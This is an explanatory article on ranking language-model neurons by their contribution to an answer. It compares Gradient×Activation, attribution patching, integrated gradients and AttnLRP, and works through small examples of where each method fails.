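# Gradient×Activation and AttnLRP as methods for finding the neurons behind a language model's answer

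## What it means to rank neurons for an answer

A large language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. It computes those scores using hundreds of thousands of small units called neurons. Neuron attribution gives each neuron a share of the credit for one output token, the answer token, so that researchers can rank the neurons and study or alter the top ones. Two common methods are Gradient×Activation, which multiplies a neuron's activation by a derivative, and AttnLRP, which uses a set of rules to pass the output score backward through the network.

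*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) lists three uses for such importance scores: pruning a model, tracing the circuit behind a behaviour, and editing safety behaviour such as refusal. All three depend on the assumption that a high score marks a component the model depends on. Testing that assumption requires agreeing on what a neuron is, what number the score explains, and how to turn thousands of scores into one list.

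### The residual stream and the MLP layer

Current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that each hold two modules. The attention module moves information between token positions. The MLP module (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network) works on each position separately. At every position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each module reads that vector, computes an update and adds it back:

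$$r^{l} = r^{l-1} + A^{l} + F^{l}$$

Here $r^{l}$ is the stream after layer $l$, $A^{l}$ is the attention update and $F^{l}$ is the MLP update. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream vector and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary token. The results are the logits, the raw scores of the candidate tokens.

The MLP update is itself a sum. Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, write it, following earlier work, in a form equivalent to

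$$F = \sum_k a_k w_k, \qquad a_k = \sigma(u_k \cdot x)$$

where $x$ is the vector the MLP reads, $u_k$ is an input vector and $\sigma$ a nonlinear function. Training fixes the output vector $w_k$. Only the activation $a_k$ changes from one input to the next, so neuron $k$ can do just one thing to the residual stream, which is to add more or less of $w_k$, or to subtract it.

Most open models now use a gated version. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a neuron of the SwiGLU type as having two input vectors, a gate vector $g_k$ and a linear-input vector $u_k$, whose results the model multiplies:

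$$a_k = \mathrm{Swish}(g_k \cdot x)\,(u_k \cdot x), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 all use SwiGLU, according to *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026), and Google's Gemma models use a close relative with a different gate function. The change matters for attribution because the second factor can take either sign, so a gated neuron can have a large negative activation. Suppose the dot product of $w_k$ and the answer token's row in the output matrix is −0.5. An activation of −4 then adds 2 to the answer's logit, ignoring the final normalisation. The sign of an activation alone therefore doesn't show whether the neuron raised or lowered the answer's score. The neuron may also act indirectly, by changing the input to later layers, so attribution methods trace the score back through the whole network instead of stopping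 at the dot product.

### Rival definitions of a neuron

By default, "neuron" means one hidden channel of an MLP layer, with activation $a_k$ and output vector $w_k$. Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 352,256 in all.

Some circuit studies have used the coordinates of the MLP's output vector instead. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the two choices in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences whose verb must agree with the subject. Circuits built from hidden channels were about 100 times smaller than those built from output coordinates. They hypothesize that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each hidden channel separately, which gives individual channels a special status that output coordinates lack. They also treat the same channel at two token positions as separate units, since it may matter at one position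 and not at the other.

Attention modules have no hidden layer of this kind, but their updates also split into scaled vectors. *RACE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method that ranks neurons by how consistently they contribute to their own module's update, counts each channel entering the attention output matrix as an attention neuron. Yu and Ananiadou further split each channel's contribution by source position. By their formula, the final vector that Llama-7B computes for a ten-token prompt is a sum of about 1.66 million vectors, most of them from attention.

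Eswar and colleagues instead use "neuron" to mean a whole row of a weight matrix, taken from any of the seven matrices in a layer (four in attention, three in the MLP). Llama 3.1 8B has 1,376,256 such rows. Each MLP hidden channel has one row in the gate matrix and another in the linear-input matrix, and zeroing either one sets the channel's activation to zero, because the activation is a product with one factor from each row. Zeroing a row of the MLP's output matrix instead deletes one coordinate of the layer's update, to which every hidden channel in the layer contributes. "The top 1% of neurons" can therefore mean different things in two papers on the same model, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

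### The attribution target

An attribution method explains one number, called the attribution target. It is usually the answer token's logit, its probability, its log probability, or the difference between its logit and another token's. The model turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each logit and divides the result by the sum of the exponentials over the vocabulary.

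A small example from Yu and Ananiadou shows that two neurons can change a token's logit by different amounts but its probability by the same amount. In a vocabulary of four tokens with logits 1, 2, 3 and 4, the first token has a probability of 0.03. A neuron that adds 3, 1, 1 and 1 to the four logits raises that probability to 0.20. A neuron that adds 6, 4, 4 and 4 also raises it to 0.20, since the extra 3 on every token cancels in the softmax. The second neuron looks twice as important if we measure the change in the first token's logit, but the two are equal if we measure the change in the first token's margin over the fourth, which both neurons move from −3 to −1.

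Probability also distorts effects, because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Log probability is less distorted when the probability is low, but it saturates when the probability is high. *Forbidden Facts* (2023) gives the example of a model going from 99% to 99.9999% confidence, which raises the log probability by only 0.01 but the log-odds by about 9.2. Saturation also affects any method that uses derivatives of the log probability, since the derivative with respect to the answer's own logit is $1 - p$. At 99% confidence this factor is 0.01, which shrinks the scores of neurons that act through that logit.

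*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) points out that logits can also reveal components that push an answer down, whereas after the softmax a demoted token and an average one may both have probabilities near zero. The weakness of logits is their arbitrary baseline, as in the four-token example.

When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda put the most trust in the logit margin, the difference between the logits of two tokens. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) observes that this margin equals the log-odds the model assigns between the tokens. Anything that raises both logits equally cancels out. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a neuron that promotes city names in general scores well if the target is the logit of the answer, "Rome". If the target is the margin of "Rome" over "Paris", that neuron scores close to zero, and the ranking favours neurons that distinguish between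 the two cities. The margin also rises when something only lowers the logit of the wrong answer, so the individual logits still need checking.

The choice affects experimental results. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) swapped in activations from altered prompts in GPT-2 XL to locate factual recall, and measured the effects of the same swaps using both probability and the logit margin. A ratio of how strongly the effects favoured the last token of the subject's name was 4.33 with probability and 1.22 with the logit margin.

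### From one prompt to a ranking

A researcher first scores every neuron at every chosen token position. Wang and colleagues call each pair of prompt and position an observation, and on MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, the tokens that the model Qwen3-4B generated gave them 98,560. Positions matter a good deal here. When they ranked MLP neurons with RACE over all generated tokens and set the top 1% in each layer to zero, accuracy on MBPP+ fell from 82.28% to 3.17%. A ranking built from only the first generated token of each answer brought it down to 70.37%. (In both runs they had first removed neurons that also ranked high on general text.)

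A neuron's score is positive if the neuron raised the attribution target and negative if it lowered it. The researcher can keep the signs, take absolute values, or set negative scores to zero. The table shows invented scores for three neurons over four observations, with the average under each option.

| Neuron | Obs. 1 | Obs. 2 | Obs. 3 | Obs. 4 | Signs kept | Magnitude | Negatives clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
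| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | **2.0** | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 6 | −5 | −1 | 1.5 | 4.5 | **3.0** |
| C | −6 | −6 | −6 | 2 | −4.0 | **5.0** | 0.5 |

Each treatment ranks a different neuron first. Neuron A gives steady, modest support to the answer. Neuron B supports it strongly on two observations and works against it on the other two, but clipping removes the negative scores. Neuron C ranks first by magnitude but mostly works against the answer, so suppressing it would probably strengthen the answer rather than weaken it.

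Wang and colleagues set negative scores to zero when they build rankings from Gradient×Activation and AttnLRP. In their refusal experiments, Eswar and colleagues instead keep only the negative part of each score. Their target is the margin between tokens that open a refusal ("Unfortunately") and tokens that open a compliant reply ("Sure"), and they want to find the rows that promote compliance. Removing those rows should leave the model refusing.

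The order and weights used in averaging both affect the ranking. Clipping neuron B's scores before averaging gives 3.0, while clipping after averaging gives 1.5. Pooling all token positions gives a problem with a 500-token answer ten times the weight of one with a 50-token answer. An average also discards the spread, so a neuron that contributes a little on every input can tie with one that contributes a lot on a few. Wang and colleagues criticize averaged attribution scores mainly for this loss of spread, and Bayesian rankings are one response to it.

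The last decision is whether to select neurons from the whole model at once or layer by layer. Arora and colleagues take the highest-scoring neurons from the whole model. Wang and colleagues take the same number from every layer, because RACE scores grow with depth and a single global list would consist mostly of late-layer neurons. This makes sense for RACE, which measures each neuron against its own module's update. There is less reason to do it with gradient-based scores, which express every neuron's share in units of the same attribution target and so can, at least in principle, be compared across layers. Taking a fixed number per layer also selects neurons in layers that contribute almost nothing to the task. Eswar and colleagues pool all rows globally in their general test, but for refusal they convert scores to percentile ranks within each layer before comparing prompts, which is something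 of a compromise between the two approaches.

### Changing the selected neurons

A ranking is a prediction about what would happen if the neurons' activations were different, so researchers test it by changing them. The simplest intervention is suppression, also called zero ablation, in which the researcher sets the selected activations to zero during inference and observes the output. Mean replacement, or mean ablation, sets each activation to its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled because zero has no special meaning for an activation. If a neuron's activation is normally near 3, for example, setting it to 0 may put the model in an unfamiliar state.

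Patching copies activations from a run on another prompt, and the choice of that prompt determines what the experiment detects. Patching from "The Louvre is in" into "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian translation of "The Colosseum is in" finds the parts that handle the language. Suppression doesn't separate the two, because it removes all the information in the activation.

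The result also depends on which way activations are copied. Copying them from an altered prompt into the original run shows which parts the behaviour needs, while copying them from the original run into the altered one shows which parts are enough to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with logic gates. If either of two components is enough to produce the answer (an OR gate), disabling one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. If the answer requires both (an AND gate), restoring only one changes nothing. Real models contain something like an OR gate, because they have backup components that take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up about 70% of the lost effect, so the original component looked much weaker than it was.

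A score also has a reference point, which should match the intervention. Multiplying a derivative by the full activation estimates the effect of suppressing the neuron by setting that activation to zero. When Arora and colleagues have a matched altered prompt, they instead multiply the derivative by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts, which estimates the effect of a patch.

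### Which neurons matter, and for what

One reason to rank neurons is to find which ones produced a particular answer. Arora and colleagues did this for a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and found 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that scored above their threshold. Such a list can rightly include neurons that handle English or the format of the question, since the answer depended on them.

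Finding the neurons that matter for one task and little else requires a second set of data. Wang and colleagues also rank neurons on WikiText-2, a corpus of Wikipedia articles, and skip the ones that score high there. Without this filter, suppressing ten or more neurons per layer in Qwen3-4B severely damaged its output in general. Eswar and colleagues compare matched harmful and benign prompts, and penalize rows that matter for ordinary text. Both groups aim for specificity, the degree to which suppressing the selected neurons harms the target task and spares others.

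Pruning concerns the model as a whole, and the bottom of the list matters more than the top. Eswar and colleagues use the next-token loss on WikiText-2 as the target and check whether the model still works after they remove its lowest-ranked rows.

The same scoring formula can serve all of these purposes with a different target and different comparison data, so it is easy to judge a ranking by a purpose it was not built for. For example, if suppressing the top-ranked neurons for a coding answer also ruins the model's arithmetic, the ranking has failed to find neurons specific to that answer, but it may still have correctly identified neurons the answer depended on.

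## Gradient×Activation: derivation and failures

We can measure a neuron's effect on an answer directly by suppressing the neuron and rerunning the model. Gradient×Activation (GxAct) estimates this effect without the rerun by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of the attribution target with respect to that activation, taken at the model's normal state. The estimate is exact if the target changes linearly as the activation falls to zero, and loses accuracy when the change is nonlinear. GxAct can also fail when its estimate is accurate, because the effect of suppressing one neuron on its own is sometimes the wrong quantity to rank neurons by.

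### The Taylor estimate

Write $M(a_k)$ for the attribution target as a function of neuron $k$'s activation at one token position, with the prompt fixed and every later computation redone. A first-order Taylor expansion replaces this function with its tangent line at the actual activation:

$$M(a_k') \approx M(a_k) + (a_k' - a_k)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}$$

Suppression sets $a_k'$ to zero. Rearranging gives the predicted drop in the target:

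$$M(a_k) - M(0) \approx a_k\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}$$

The right-hand side is the GxAct score. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and the derivative is 0.2, the score is 0.6, which is the predicted drop in the target when the neuron is suppressed. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) interprets the same product this way for the inputs of a network. The derivative covers direct and indirect routes from the neuron to the output.

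Zero can give way to any other reference activation $a_k^0$:

$$M(a_k) - M(a_k^0) \approx (a_k - a_k^0)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}$$

When the reference comes from a run on another prompt, the method is called attribution patching (AtP), which uses gradients to estimate the effect of activation patching. Researchers had used similar formulas to prune networks since about 2016, and Neel Nanda proposed this version for language models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the first systematic study of it in *AtP* (2024). Their formula has the opposite sign because it estimates the change caused by the patch.

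The accuracy of Gradient×Activation depends on whether the researcher takes the derivative before or after the neuron's nonlinearity. Patching at either point has the same effect on the model, but Kramár and colleagues use the activation after the nonlinearity because the target is then closer to a linear function of the activation. Zhang and Wang (2026) provide some support for this in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. A correction for curvature removed 56–67% of the error for neurons scored before the nonlinearity, but only 2–7% for neurons scored after it. They attribute the smaller reduction to near-linearity.

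### One backward pass for every neuron

GxAct needs one forward pass to record the activations and one backward pass to compute the derivative for every neuron at every position. AtP adds a forward pass on the second prompt. Direct suppression needs a separate forward pass for each neuron at each position, so scoring all of Llama-7B's neurons on a ten-token prompt would take about 3.5 million passes. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron-position pairs for Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

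They therefore use AtP as a filter, ranking components by the size of the estimate and then patching the top ones directly, which they call verification. Verification removes neurons whose scores were too high, but it misses important neurons with scores near zero because they rank too low to be patched. In their tests on Pythia, a family of open research models, AtP still found the most important components with fewer forward passes than the alternatives they tried, such as patching random subsets or fixed blocks. To check for missed neurons, they patch random subsets of the low-ranked ones and calculate an upper confidence bound on the largest effect among them.

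### A saturated pair of neurons

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, illustrate saturation with a small network that computes

$$z = \min(1,\ a_1 + a_2), \qquad a_1 = a_2 = 1$$

The sum is 2, above the cap of 1, so a small change in either activation leaves $z$ at 1. Both derivatives are therefore zero, and so are both neurons' GxAct scores. Suppressing neuron 1 alone leaves $z$ at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, and so does suppressing neuron 2 alone. Suppressing both takes $z$ from 1 to 0.

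GxAct correctly estimates the effect of suppressing each neuron alone here. Patching the neurons one at a time would give the same two zeros, so a better approximation to single patches can't solve the problem. With activations of 1.5 and 0.2, however, its estimate for neuron 1 is wrong, because the derivatives are still zero but suppressing that neuron reduces $z$ from 1 to 0.2.

Integrated gradients (IG) averages the derivative along a path from a reference state to the actual one. On a straight path the score is

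$$\mathrm{IG}_k = (a_k - a_k^0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}\Big(a^0 + \alpha\,(a - a^0)\Big)\,d\alpha$$

where $a$ and $a^0$ hold the activations of all the neurons on the path. Starting from zero in the example, the sum at fraction $\alpha$ of the way is $2\alpha$. The derivative is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 after that, so its average is 0.5 and each neuron scores 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, the full change in $z$ between the ends of the path.

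| Activations | $z$ | GxAct | Drop from suppressing each alone | IG from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.4 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 1.5 and 0.2 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.8, 0 | 0.88, 0.12 |

IG gives 0.5 only because its path moves both neurons together. Zhang and Wang instead integrate over one component at a time and leave the others in their normal state. In the example, raising neuron 1 from 0 to 1 while neuron 2 stays at 1 never changes $z$, so this version gives neuron 1 a score of zero. With enough steps, it converges on the exact effect of patching that component alone, so it also misses redundancy.

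Separate paths also take much more computation. A joint path with ten steps takes ten backward passes for all the neurons on it, while separate paths take ten for each component. For attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention module) in models of 8 billion parameters or more, Zhang and Wang estimate that separate ten-step paths would take about 25 GPU-days per task. Llama 3.1 8B has 448 times as many MLP neurons as attention heads, so separate paths for its neurons would take proportionally more backward passes.

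### Repairs for flat and curved targets

In practice, IG replaces the integral with a sum over a few points. With five evenly spaced steps, the points in the saturation example are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The derivative is nonzero only at the first two, so each neuron scores 0.4 and the total is 0.8 instead of 1.

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) observed similar flat stretches in a real model. They scored edges, the connections between components, and tested on indirect object identification (IOI), in which the model completes a sentence like "When Ann and Tom went out, Ann gave a drink to" with the right name. On a five-step path, the gradient was close to zero in the first and last fifths. They replace the straight line with a path that adapts to the model. At each step, the activation moves in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output closer to its output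 on the altered prompt. Choosing this direction requires an additional gradient at each step. On versions of GPT-2, circuits built from the resulting scores were up to 17.7% more faithful than those from earlier gradient methods.

A flat stretch is not an error in itself. Half of the path in the saturation example is flat, and the exact integral still gives 0.5. Adding steps to the straight path would also fix the sum. Bending the path can change how the credit is split. For example, if neuron 1 rises to 1 before neuron 2 starts to move, neuron 1 gets all the credit.

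Shrikumar and colleagues propose DeepLIFT, which runs a forward pass on the reference and then one backward pass. It replaces the derivative of each nonlinearity with the change in output divided by the change in input, both measured from the reference. In the example, the sum rises by 2 and $z$ rises by 1 between the zero reference and the actual state, so the ratio is 0.5 and each neuron scores 0.5.

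Relevance patching (RelP) also changes the backward pass. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score MLP neurons as activation times gradient, but computes the gradient on a locally linear replacement for the model, with each nonlinearity frozen at its forward value. RelP takes about as much compute as GxAct. The paper treats the scores as hypotheses and tests the selected neurons by intervention. RelP is related to layer-wise relevance propagation, which also gives each neuron 0.5 in the saturation example if its rules treat the cap as a single step.

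The softmax in attention is another source of saturation. When a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, a small change in a key or query (the vectors that determine the weights) has almost no effect, but a full patch may move the weight elsewhere. AtP\*, the improved method from Kramár and colleagues, recomputes the attention weights exactly for each patched key or query and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. For all keys and queries together, this takes less compute than two extra forward passes, and it greatly reduced the number of important keys and queries that AtP missed. The recomputation doesn't correct the score of an earlier MLP neuron that acts through the same saturated head, since that neuron's gradient still passes through the softmax.

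Zhang and Wang keep the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. For one suppressed neuron, their correction amounts to

$$M(a_k) - M(0) \approx a_k\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k} - \frac{1}{2}\,a_k^2\,\frac{\partial^2 M}{\partial a_k^2}$$

A backward pass through the first backward pass computes the new term. The second derivative has to cover the whole network. In tests across three model families, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based on the activation function alone produced errors above 750%.

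They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. For attention heads in GPT-2 on the IOI task, the correction lowered the error from 18.07% to 12.00%. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps, each with its own correction, lowered it to 2.97%. On the same task in Pythia-410M, the single-step correction overshot and raised the error from 22.34% to 47.48%, while five steps lowered it to 18.03%.

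The error on factual recall barely fell. In Llama 3.1 8B, five steps reduced it from 53.19% to 48.69%. In Gemma-2-2B, ten-step integrated gradients left an error of 40.57%, nearly the same as the five-step correction. This is odd, because integrating over one component's patch should converge on the exact effect. Either the target changes very abruptly along the path, or the integral and the direct patch measured slightly different things.

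The correction also makes GxAct much slower, because it takes two backward passes for each component. Zhang and Wang suggest applying it only where the second-order term is large relative to the first-order estimate. On GPT-2, this kept 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation. But testing which components need correcting uses the same second derivative as the correction, so this should save computation mainly when the correction has several steps. In the saturation example, the correction does nothing, because the function is flat around the actual activations and its second derivative is zero too.

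Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, estimate the errors from a sample. In each MLP layer they patch 256 neurons directly. Some are the neurons with the largest estimates, and the others cover the full range of estimates. They add the median error of this second group to the estimate of every neuron they didn't patch. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this left 17–26% less error than spending the same time on verification alone. It took one to two seconds per layer for each prompt.

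This helps more with effect sizes than with rankings. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, and adding one constant to every unpatched neuron can't change the order of their signed scores. In the study, the accuracy of gradient estimates also varied widely by task. To reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect, verification alone needed 32 direct patches per layer for subject–verb agreement, 2,416 for IOI and 5,664 for factual completion.

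Errors may also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang, Zheng and Wang learned each attention head's typical error from a few prompts and used it to correct the head's estimated average effect on other prompts. In two Qwen models, this cut the error in the averages by 75–79% on factual completion, but on indirect object identification (IOI) it raised the error by 52% in one of them.

### Confident predictions

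If the attribution target is the answer token's probability $p$, the softmax adds a flat region of its own. The derivative of $p$ with respect to the answer's logit $\ell$ is

$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \ell} = p\,(1-p)$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 when the answer's probability $p$ is 0.5, 0.0099 when $p$ is 0.99 and about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.9999. Suppose the answer leads the only other candidate token by 4.6 logits, which gives it a probability of 0.99. If one neuron supplies the whole margin, suppressing it lowers the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.49. GxAct predicts a drop of $4.6 \times 0.0099$, or about 0.05.

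The choice of target may not affect the ranking of neurons on a single prompt. The derivative of $p$ with respect to any activation equals $p$ times the derivative of $\log p$, so both targets put the neurons in the same order. With only two candidate tokens, the logit margin gives the same order. But averaging across prompts can distort the ranking. With $p$ as the target, a neuron that adds 2 to the margin on prompts where $p$ is 0.99 has an average score of about 0.02, while one that adds 0.5 on prompts where $p$ is 0.5 averages 0.125. The second neuron ranks higher because the model was less certain on its prompts. Log probability distorts averages in a similar way.

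Switching to the logit margin fixes this and requires no extra computation, but the researcher has to choose a comparison token. Yao and colleagues study subject–verb agreement, where "are" is the obvious alternative to "is", and their target is in effect the margin between the two. Kramár and colleagues use log probability for their main results. They point out that the margin may favour AtP because it is linear in the final logits, and that the comparison token may mean little when several continuations are plausible.

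### Cancellation between paths

A neuron can raise the answer's logit directly while causing later layers to lower it. The total effect is then a small difference between two large numbers. Suppose suppressing a neuron removes a direct contribution of 2.0 and an indirect contribution of −1.8, for a true total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect contribution by 10%, the estimate becomes $2.0 - 1.98 = 0.02$. This is ten times too small, so the neuron drops far down the ranking.

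GradDrop, the other change in AtP\*, counteracts such cancellations. Kramár and colleagues compute the scores once per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. When the dropped layer carries the indirect effect, the score reflects the full direct effect. They then average the absolute values of the scores and rescale the result slightly to make up for the runs in which the neuron's own layer was dropped.

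GradDrop adds one backward pass per layer, or 32 for a 32-layer model, although reusing intermediate results roughly halves the added computation. It also averages absolute values, which discards the sign of each effect. A researcher who wants only the neurons that support the answer has to determine the sign another way, such as by verification.

In a test on MLP neurons in Pythia-12B, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the three most important neurons that AtP had missed. The test used one prompt in which the model names the country Barcelona is in and a second prompt about Beijing. For two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation, perhaps two indirect effects that cancel.

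The benefit shrinks when researchers average over many prompts, because effects that nearly cancel on one prompt usually don't cancel on another. Kramár and colleagues recommend plain AtP for ranking neurons over a set of prompts.

How important a neuron is when later layers compensate for its loss is also debatable. Kramár and colleagues rank neurons by total effect, so these neurons rank low even when the effect is measured exactly. A researcher who wants only direct effects can skip the backward pass and compute every neuron's contribution to the output from the residual stream. This misses any neuron that affects the output only through later layers, including every MLP neuron before the final token position.

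### Inactive neurons and the reference value

An inactive neuron always has a GxAct score of zero, because the formula multiplies the derivative by an activation of zero. If $a_1$ is 0 and $a_2$ is 0.5 in the example, then $z$ is 0.5 and both derivatives are 1, but the scores are 0 and 0.5. Neuron 1's score correctly predicts that suppressing it would change nothing, since its activation is already zero. But the score doesn't measure how the neuron's inactivity affected the output. If neuron 1 normally has an activation of 0.5 on prompts of this kind, then $z$ is 0.5 instead of 1 because neuron 1 is inactive.

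With a nonzero reference, such neurons can receive nonzero scores. If $a_1^0 = 0.5$, neuron 1 scores $(0 - 0.5) \times 1 = -0.5$, because its departure from the reference lowered $z$ by 0.5. Using a matched prompt as the reference takes one extra forward pass, while using mean activations requires running the model over a dataset once. Each reference also has cases where it fails. Under AtP, a neuron with the same activation on both prompts scores zero even if the model could produce neither answer without it.

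A neuron's score can change greatly with the reference. If a neuron has an activation of 3 and a derivative of 0.5, it scores 1.5 against zero, 0.1 against a mean of 2.8, and −1 against an altered prompt on which its activation is 5. IG also depends on the reference. Starting the saturation example from 0.5 and 0.5 gives both neurons a score of zero, because $z$ is already 1 at the start of the path.

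There is no correct reference. Shrikumar and colleagues advise choosing one by deciding what the differences should be measured against, and they sometimes average over several. For images of handwritten digits, they use a blank background. For DNA, they use either the typical frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of the sequence. Averaging over references takes little extra compute with GxAct, because the gradient at the actual activations is the same for every reference, whereas IG requires a new path for each one.

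A distant reference also makes the linear estimate less reliable, because the second-order error grows with the square of the distance. Zhang and Wang replaced activations with zeros or with activations from random tokens or other prompts, and their correction usually removed 78–90% of the error on three of the models. Curvature therefore affects estimates of suppression as well as patching.

### Interactions between neurons

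Adding up the scores of a set of neurons predicts the effect of suppressing them together only if the target is linear in all of them jointly. The sum is too low when neurons are redundant, as in the saturated pair, where the scores add up to 0 but the true joint effect is 1. When each neuron's effect depends on the other, the sum is too high. For example, if $z = a_1 a_2$ and both activations are 1, each neuron scores 1, for a total of 2, but suppressing both lowers $z$ by only 1.

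IG gives each neuron 0.5 in both cases but needs one backward pass per step. It is less accurate on $z = \min(a_1, a_2)$ with activations of 1 and 2. Neuron 1 is the smaller of the two along the whole straight path from zero, so IG attributes all of $z$ to it, although suppressing either neuron reduces $z$ to zero. Shrikumar and colleagues found the same weakness in the basic version of DeepLIFT and added a rule that tracks positive and negative contributions separately. The rule approximates the Shapley value, which is the average change in output from adding a neuron, taken over every order in which the neurons can be added. The Shapley value is 0.5 for each neuron in all three examples, but computing it exactly requires testing every subset of neurons, and the number of subsets doubles with each additional neuron.

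The second-order expansion has a term for each pair of neurons, or about 62 billion terms in Llama-7B even at a single token position. Zhang and Wang omit these terms because they matter only when several components change at once. Zhang, Zheng and Wang warn that accurate estimates of individual effects don't guarantee that a circuit will remain valid when a researcher intervenes on all of it together.

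Patching random subsets picks up some interactions with less compute. Kramár and colleagues patch each component with probability $q$ and compare the average effect of subsets with and without a given neuron. They treat interactions as a source of bias because they want the effect of each neuron alone. The bias is useful for the saturated pair. Suppressing neuron 1 matters only when neuron 2 is also in the subset, so each neuron gets an estimate of $q$. At $q = 0.5$ this equals the Shapley value, but suppressing half the neurons in a real model would ruin its output. At $q = 0.01$ the model may still work, but the estimate for each neuron in the pair is only 0.01, and it takes many forward passes to distinguish such a small effect from the noise of other neurons.

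Once a researcher has a list of neurons, suppressing them all together measures their joint effect exactly and takes one forward pass per prompt. The test covers only the neurons on the list, which would exclude both neurons in the saturated pair because GxAct would have given each a score of zero.

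## Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the answer's score, layer by layer, among the units that produced it. A unit's share is called its relevance. Because LRP divides up the values the model computed, a saturated neuron can receive relevance even where its derivative is zero. Bach and colleagues introduced LRP for image classifiers in 2015, and AttnLRP extends it to transformers. LRP needs a rule for every operation in the model, and several sets of rules look reasonable but lead to different rankings of neurons.

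### Conservation and the epsilon rule

LRP follows a conservation principle, which is that the total relevance stays the same at every layer. If $\ell$ is the answer token's logit and $R_i^{l}$ is the relevance of unit $i$ at layer $l$, then

$$\sum_i R_i^{0} = \sum_i R_i^{1} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{L} = \ell$$

Each sum covers all token positions. For a linear layer $z_j = \sum_i W_{ji}x_i + b_j$, the usual way to divide the relevance is the epsilon rule:

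$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{W_{ji}\,x_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j$$

Each input receives relevance in proportion to its contribution to the output. Suppose one input contributes 6 to $z$ and another contributes −2, so that $z = 4$. If $z$ has a relevance of 2, the first input receives $6/4 \times 2 = 3$ and the second receives −1. The two scores still add up to 2, and the second is negative because that input reduced $z$.

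The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If the contributions are 6 and −5.9, then $z$ is only 0.1, and a relevance of 2 splits into 120 and −118. These shares still add up to 2, so conservation doesn't prevent very large individual scores. Many different divisions also satisfy conservation, including one that gives the whole logit to an arbitrary neuron.

### Rules for nonlinear operations

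In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) use first-order Taylor expansions to derive rules for the nonlinear parts of a transformer. They replace each operation with a linear approximation, assign relevance to each input in proportion to its term in the approximation, and then decide how to treat the remaining constant term.

| Operation | Rule | Total relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Elementwise function, $y = f(x)$ | $R_x = R_y$ | Conserved |
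| Normalisation, $y_i = x_i / g(x)$ | $R_{x_i} = R_{y_i}$ | Conserved |
| Product, $z = pq$ | $R_p = R_q = \tfrac12 R_z$ | Conserved |
| Softmax, $s = \mathrm{softmax}(x)$ | $R_{x_i} = x_i\big(R_{s_i} - s_i \sum_j R_{s_j}\big)$ | Partly absorbed by a constant |

An elementwise function such as Swish has one input and one output, so the input takes all the relevance.

Normalisation divides every coordinate by a common factor $g(x)$, such as the root mean square of the vector. Doubling the vector leaves the result almost unchanged, so an expansion at the actual input assigns more than 99% of the relevance to the expansion's constant term. AttnLRP treats $g(x)$ as a fixed number, as Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. Achtibat and colleagues show that the same rule follows from expanding at zero.

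AttnLRP's product rule gives different scores from GxAct. Take $z = pq$ with $p = 2$ and $q = 3$. The derivative with respect to $p$ is 3, so $p$ has a GxAct score of $2 \times 3 = 6$, and $q$ also scores 6. The total is 12, twice the output. AttnLRP gives each factor 3, so the scores sum to the output of 6. This equal split is the Shapley value when the reference is zero.

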